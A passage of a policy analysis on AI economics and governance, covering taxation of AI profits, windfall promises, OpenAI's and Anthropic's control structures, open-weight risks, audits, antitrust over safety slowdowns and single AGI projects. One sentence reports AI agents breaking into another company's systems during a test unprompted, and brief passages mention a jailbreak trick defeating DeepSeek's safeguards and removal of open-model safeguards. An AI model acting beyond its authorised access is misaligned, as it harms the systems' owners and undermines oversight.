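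Some profits don't reward investment. According to a summary, *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the two economists would exempt the normal return on capital but heavily tax income from things nobody can produce more of, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. In practice, it would be hard to tell how much of an AI company's profit comes from a unique dataset and how much comes from good engineering.

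In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use more and more of the resources themselves, so a tax on human consumption misses much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat the taxation of these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much of a forest to cut each year. The best rate depends on people's discount rate, which is how much less they value a benefit for each year they have to wait. In a simple textbook version of the problem:

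best yearly harvest = discount rate × size of the stock

Suppose AI systems hold $100 billion of resources, which grow by 20% a year before tax. With a discount rate of 5%, the government takes $5 billion in the first year. With a rate of 2% it takes only $2 billion, but it leaves more to grow, and after about 36 years its yearly revenue is higher. A forest can't hide its trees or lobby the forester, however. The calculation assumes that people still have enough control over the AI systems to collect the tax. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the Brookings edition of *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

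An owner who uses a fortune to build data centres or buy a television network, instead of spending it on luxuries, pays little consumption tax. This weakness matters more for limiting power than for raising revenue. The tax does less damage to investment than any other, but that also makes it the least effective at stopping owners from accumulating control. A government worried about concentration might tax very large fortunes directly and accept slower growth, a political choice that can't be settled with a model of efficient taxation.

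Consumption taxes work reasonably well across borders. France can charge value-added tax on a subscription to an American AI assistant because the subscriber lives in France. French businesses can usually reclaim the tax on AI they use for production. Taxing the American company's profits is much harder, since the company can report most of them elsewhere. Several countries have taxed large technology companies' local revenue instead, and the United States has threatened those countries with tariffs. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

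Capital flight limits what taxes can achieve, but some capital is easier to move than the rest. A data centre stays where it is built, though a company can build its next one in another country. It can also transfer ownership of its software to a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork.

Athey and Scott Morton's model, in which a foreign supplier's fees go abroad, suggests that a dominant supplier might bear much of a tax on AI use. If firms will pay at most $6 a unit before returning to their old methods, a $1 tax leaves the supplier with at most $5. Where suppliers compete and prices are already close to cost, customers would pay the tax.

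### Promises to share a windfall

Companies could also promise in advance to give some of their profits away. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a binding commitment that would apply only if a company's profits became extraordinary. A company might sign while that still looked unlikely, because the promise would cost it almost nothing. A simple version is:

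payment = r × (profit − threshold)

If the threshold is 1% of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion, and the rate r on profit above it is 50%, a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $200 billion. Nvidia, whose latest quarterly profit implies about $260 billion a year, would owe nothing, so the clause would not reduce the concentration that exists now.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement when it first took money from outside investors in 2019. It capped their returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would have gone to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. The non-profit instead received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This was probably a good trade for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes merely very successful. But if OpenAI captures a large part of the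 world economy, the case the cap was meant for, the non-profit could get far less than under the old terms.

Anthropic's newer promise, set out in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), commits 5% of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add 2% for each 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups of people. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the first contribution at 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November, the day Anthropic's flotation closed.

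That would make it one of the largest charitable funds in the world, but its money comes to a one-time payment of about $9 per person worldwide. The shares carry no ordinary votes, and Anthropic wholly owns the company that holds them. The fund may spread considerable income, including to people outside the United States, but the company's board decides whether it grows.

A government could make such payments compulsory with a windfall tax, but this could discourage investment. For example, a project that costs $8 billion and has a 10% chance of earning $100 billion is worth trying, because it earns $10 billion on average. If the government takes 30% of the earnings, the average falls to $7 billion, which is less than the project costs. If the government also refunds 30% of the cost, whether or not the project succeeds, investors risk only $5.6 billion and the project is worthwhile again.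 A windfall tax can therefore preserve the incentive to make risky investments, but only if taxpayers also share the losses.

### What would a public stake pay?

A public wealth fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to everybody. For a stake s in companies with combined profits P, which pay out a fraction d to N people:

payment per person = s × P × d / N

The figures below illustrate a hypothetical case in which the public owns 10% of the companies and the companies pay out half of their profits.

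| Combined yearly profits | Payment if shared among 340 million Americans | Payment if shared among 8.2 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $147 | $6 |
| $10 trillion | $1,471 | $61 |

The profit in the first row is already nearly four times Nvidia's present profit. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, so even with $10 trillion of profits the public would need to own more than 80% of the companies. Shares alone are unlikely to replace most people's wages unless AI profits become enormous, in which case governments could also raise much more through taxes.

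How a public fund gets its shares matters as much as what they pay. If it buys them at a fair price, that price already includes the profits investors expect, so the public comes out ahead only if AI does better than expected. The shares could still be useful insurance, since they would probably pay most if many people lost work. If the government takes shares as a tax or in exchange for subsidies, it transfers wealth from the current owners, who may then invest less.

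A national fund can give citizens a share of AI profits made in other countries. Norway's oil fund, worth around $2 trillion, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. Norwegians therefore receive some of the profits from American AI, even though Norway has no leading AI company. Countries with no savings would need a gift or an international agreement to do the same, and no government has yet offered to share its AI tax revenue with the rest of the world.

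Universal payments could give people some power over employers, because someone with a secure income can refuse a bad job. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. But the experiment couldn't show what would happen if an entire country relied on such payments.

The more serious objection is that people would depend on the state. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Voters could at least punish him at the next election, where the dividend became a main issue. People whose government no longer needed their taxes or their work would depend heavily on the vote as their last protection. A state that owned 10% of its AI companies would also lose dividends whenever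 its regulators imposed a costly rule on those companies.

### OpenAI's foundation and its first test

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that doesn't share ordinary shareholders' interests has a say over the board. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty, so someone who loses a job to an AI system can't.

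| | OpenAI | Anthropic since its flotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects and removes most directors? | OpenAI Foundation (all of them) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) |
| Who elects the others? | There are no others | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders' company |
| Who chooses the members of that foundation or trust? | Its own directors | Its existing trustees |

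The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that emerged from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, formally has complete power over the company's board. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so in a dispute the foundation's directors would mostly have been judging their own decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring proceed on conditions, including that the foundation's safety committee keep its power to stop a model's release.

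An earlier version of this arrangement failed publicly in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive but couldn't keep him out. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and couldn't easily replace Microsoft's money and computers.

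OpenAI may face new pressure from shareholders. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Altman argued at the same time that AI should be broadly distributed, not controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). But giving a billion people access to ChatGPT would not give them a vote on who runs OpenAI.

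### What changed when Anthropic went public

Before Anthropic's flotation, its ordinary shareholders elected two directors, its preferred investors elected one and the trust elected four, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Now the founders' single special share decides the three seats that ordinary shareholders and preferred investors used to fill. Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they controlled, while the trust kept its majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so they shouldn't gain personally when the share price rises.

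The public can now own part of the company, which partly addresses Trammell and Patel's concern about wealth growing inside private firms. But according to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, selling more shares to the public spreads income but doesn't change who controls the company.

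*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Neither holding carries ordinary votes, so these two suppliers, among Anthropic's largest, can't outvote its founders. Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, which could matter more than votes in a crisis. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these terms to put pressure on the company.

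The trust is harder to assess. It can replace a majority of the board but has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A few days before the filing, Bilanz (2026) reported in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* that the trust could block some important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

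A director whom the trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, which left the trust without the board majority the rules gave it. If the other six directors had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally have broken the tie.

No public dispute has yet shown whether the trust would remove directors against the founders' wishes. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law professor Stavros Gadinis says the structure could prevent a sale like Twitter's. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Few such companies are publicly traded, and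 those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are tiny by comparison.

These arrangements divide control among a few founders, directors and trustees, which is better than leaving it all with one person but doesn't give the public control. In October, all four of Anthropic's trustees came from American institutions, and neither company has to reserve a seat for its users, its workers or people in other countries.

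Ownership rules could go further by giving employees some control. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, although shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie. A similar rule for AI developers would give some control to people who know the company well and whom it can't easily ignore while it needs their work. It would do less for a call-centre worker in Manila whose job the company's product replaces. The rule would also weaken if AI took over the developers' own work, because they might soon have very few employees left to vote.

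## Does limiting concentration make AI less safe?

Most of the measures described so far would give capable AI, or some control over it, to more people and organizations, some of which may be careless or malicious. A regulator can watch three developers more closely than three hundred, and a company with few rivals has less reason to skip a safety test to release first. Withholding a dangerous capability is also more effective when there are fewer competitors who might soon publish the same thing.

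On the other hand, safety rules can protect leading companies from competition. If everyone depends on one developer, its mistakes and abuses affect everyone.

### How many developers would be safest?

Suppose every developer has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a serious failure each year, failures are independent, and the developers have equal shares of users.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one fails | Share of users each one has | Chance that all fail |
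| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | Almost zero |

Which column matters depends on whether the harm spreads beyond a developer's own users. If an assistant starts to give bad medical advice, it mainly harms its users, who can switch to another assistant if there is one, so having more developers is safer. But if thieves steal a model that helps them make a biological weapon, people who never used it are in danger too, so the second column matters. In that case, three developers would be as safe as one only if each cut its yearly risk to about 1.7%.

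In reality, the 5% would change with the number of developers. Racing could raise it, but competition could also lower it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

Failures at different AI developers may not be independent. If developers train their models in much the same way, models from ten developers may share the same fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

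### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, and they let outsiders inspect them and run them without permission. The OECD credits open-source development with reducing dependence on a few providers, but warns that it can also come with exclusive bundles that help first movers. Ten civil society organisations fear that Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could replace Europe's dependence on model developers with dependence on a chipmaker (letter quoted in Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

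Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, see what people do with the model, or stop them from training its safeguards away. The *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives these reasons for treating open-weight models as a distinct safety challenge.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that in 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Part of that gap probably arose because DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards, a problem that a more careful developer could correct.

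In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained one of the company's open-weight models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous it could become. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could already do. That was a reasonable basis for releasing the model, but the comparison with other open models becomes less reassuring each time it is repeated, because small increases compound. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first.

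*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, so the model didn't learn dangerous knowledge that a safeguard would then have to hide. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, and its other abilities hardly suffered. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs to recognise security flaws to program well.

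The developer of a closed model can sometimes detect misuse and respond, even when it fails to prevent it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers. Because misuse of downloaded models is harder to detect, a lack of recorded attacks with open models is weak evidence that there have been few.

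Followers are only about six months behind the frontier, so keeping a model closed mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for a new kind of attack. A government could require safety tests before a developer publishes a very capable model's parameters, and delay only those models that fail. This would reduce competition less than one might expect, because most customers don't need the best model. But it would leave the leaders without open competitors at the top of the market, where they probably earn the most. A rule in one country also can't stop releases in another, so if the United States alone restricted open models, developers everywhere could still download Chinese ones.

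### Audits and licences

An audit requirement lets a company operate while outsiders check it. A licence requirement is stricter, because the company can't release its model until someone approves it.

The United States has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies added dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for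 those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on the pledges they made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Some companies may have done more than they published, but promises are of limited use to outsiders who can't check them.

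The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm could even review safety controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. She also warns against making the process so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

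Like the cost of training a model, that expense is about the same for a small developer as for a large one. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion of revenue spends 0.04% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million spends 40%. Licences also add a delay. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits six months for approval has spent $30 million before its first sale.

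The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, used about a sixteenth of that. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model as capable as one just over the threshold today could be built with a ninth of the compute in two years. Lawmakers would then have to change the threshold or base the rule on what a model can do.

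The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), a commentary on an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that compulsory testing and a requirement to protect model weights would burden open-weight developers most. A developer can't give its weights away and also guard them from theft, so a badly written security requirement could ban open release without mentioning it.

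The investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This is true of aviation, which is very safe and, for some companies, very profitable. But two firms, Boeing and Airbus, make most large passenger jets. This is largely because jets cost so much to design, though certification makes it even harder for new firms to enter.

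Rules favour insiders most when outsiders can't read them. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a draft of its process for vetting new models with several large technology companies and had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some test questions have to stay secret, or developers would train their models to pass. But a start-up can't prepare for the process without knowing what it requires.

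A public body could run the tests and charge developers in proportion to their revenue. At 0.1%, the large developer above would pay $50 million and the small one $50,000. The tester would also no longer need to win its next contract from the company it was testing.

### Who gets the most capable models?

A developer can also sell a model widely but reserve its most dangerous abilities for selected customers. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

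This harms competition less than keeping the whole model private, since anyone can use Fable for ordinary work. But in the restricted fields, access could decide which companies win customers. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. Suppose a large security firm with Mythos finds 90 of the 100 flaws in a customer's software, while a start-up with Fable finds 60 because Fable refuses some of the work. The customer will choose the large firm even if the start-up has better staff.

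The developer needn't intend this. A famous bank is easier to check than a company of three people, so a cautious reviewer will approve the bank first. The developer may also compete with some of its applicants, or have a cloud provider as both a shareholder and a customer. The developer could reduce these problems, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing its criteria, deciding within a fixed time, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

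Such procedures are much harder to apply to a discovery that the developer keeps to itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

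Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until someone can repair it, so partial disclosure is a reasonable choice here. It still left two companies and a few governments knowing which systems were weak, while other banks, cloud providers and AI developers had to guess. The two companies rescheduled their move to newer cryptographic standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Because they said those published standards were unaffected, other organisations could make the same move without knowing the details. Those who knew the details would have had a far greater advantage if no public replacement had existed.

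The case also shows that secrecy may delay others only briefly. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third may too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

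### May competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei's September essay called for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He argued that AI was already speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start.

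Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through public statements on the day the essay appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption. The subscribers will have to show that the statements amounted to an agreement, since they may only have been several people saying they liked an idea.

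The suspicion behind the lawsuit has some basis. Suppose three developers would each spend $20 billion to release their next models six months sooner. If all three do so, none gains on the others. An agreement to wait would save each of them $20 billion, while customers would get better models six months later. The developers would save the same amount whether the danger they cited was real or an excuse.

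The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

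Unlike an ordinary cartel, a slowdown that bound only the leaders would make the market less concentrated. If the leaders waited six months and a follower six months behind did not, the follower would catch up. Amodei wants developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leaders could keep their positions relative to one another by all slowing down together, but to keep their advantage over everyone else, they would need the limits to bind followers and open-weight developers too. Such limits might be necessary for safety, but they would also make it harder for others to catch up with the leaders.

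Most of the competition experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts beside their answers or say how many held each view. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competitors. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that defence. The same expert preferred guidance because an agency can easily change or withdraw it, whereas an exemption from Congress might outlive its purpose.

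Lawyers disagree about how much current antitrust law prevents AI companies from working together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do a lot of joint safety work through existing routes. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill so that legal uncertainty doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on security. The authorities may issue new guidance anyway. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000.

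Some safety agreements between companies restrict competition more than others. Warning a rival about a new way to steal models does not harm customers, and guidance could make clear that it is legal. Agreeing on when to release the next model does restrict competition, but a government could impose the delay itself if it thought one was necessary. The companies would then not need an antitrust waiver, legislators would have to defend the limit in public, and voters could object. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves toward this approach by proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. However, Congress may take years to legislate, while companies could make a private agreement within weeks, and President Trump had already rejected calls for regulation.

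### Should there be a single project?

A government could end the race among its own developers by merging them into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Forethought, a research organisation, examined this idea for Western countries in 2024 and concluded, with great uncertainty, that it was probably bad.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain it. It might increase the United States' lead over China by combining all the available chips, which would leave more time for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and the American project might become slower and more bureaucratic. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be the most attractive target in the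 world for spies.

The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the government. When the Department of War threatened Anthropic in 2026, other companies could watch and draw their own conclusions. Under a single project, the state and the developer might be nearly the same organisation, leaving no independent company to refuse the government's demands.

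The project's founders could build in limits. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or barring the project from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying. These limits would help, but a project could abandon a written rule more easily than it could ignore a competitor. The rules would be weakest once the project was powerful enough not to need anyone's approval.

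An international AI project might spread control among countries, including those with no leading AI company. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours this as the best feasible option, but lists concentration of power among its main drawbacks. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately argues only one side, warns against any project getting far ahead of the rest of the world, but accepts that having many developers may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. Nobody has run such a project, so both arguments rest mostly on theory.

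### Which measures serve both aims?

Several measures would make AI safer without protecting large companies: public testing with fees that rise with revenue, fair procedures for access to restricted models, guidance that lets competitors share warnings, and legal protection for employees who report danger. Removing dangerous material from training data may also let developers publish some models that would otherwise be too risky. These measures impose small burdens compared with the harm from a catastrophe or a monopoly, and people who disagree about which is more likely could support all of them.

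If a model would help many people cause enormous harm, governments have to choose between letting the developer publish it, which spreads both power and the means to misuse it, and restricting it, which leaves both with the developer. A delay is easiest to justify when it has an end date and there is defensive work to do in the meantime, such as replacing weak cryptography. If no defence is in sight, the restriction may have to stay in place. The developer should then answer to an authority that can inspect and overrule it, because customers and rivals can no longer keep it in check.
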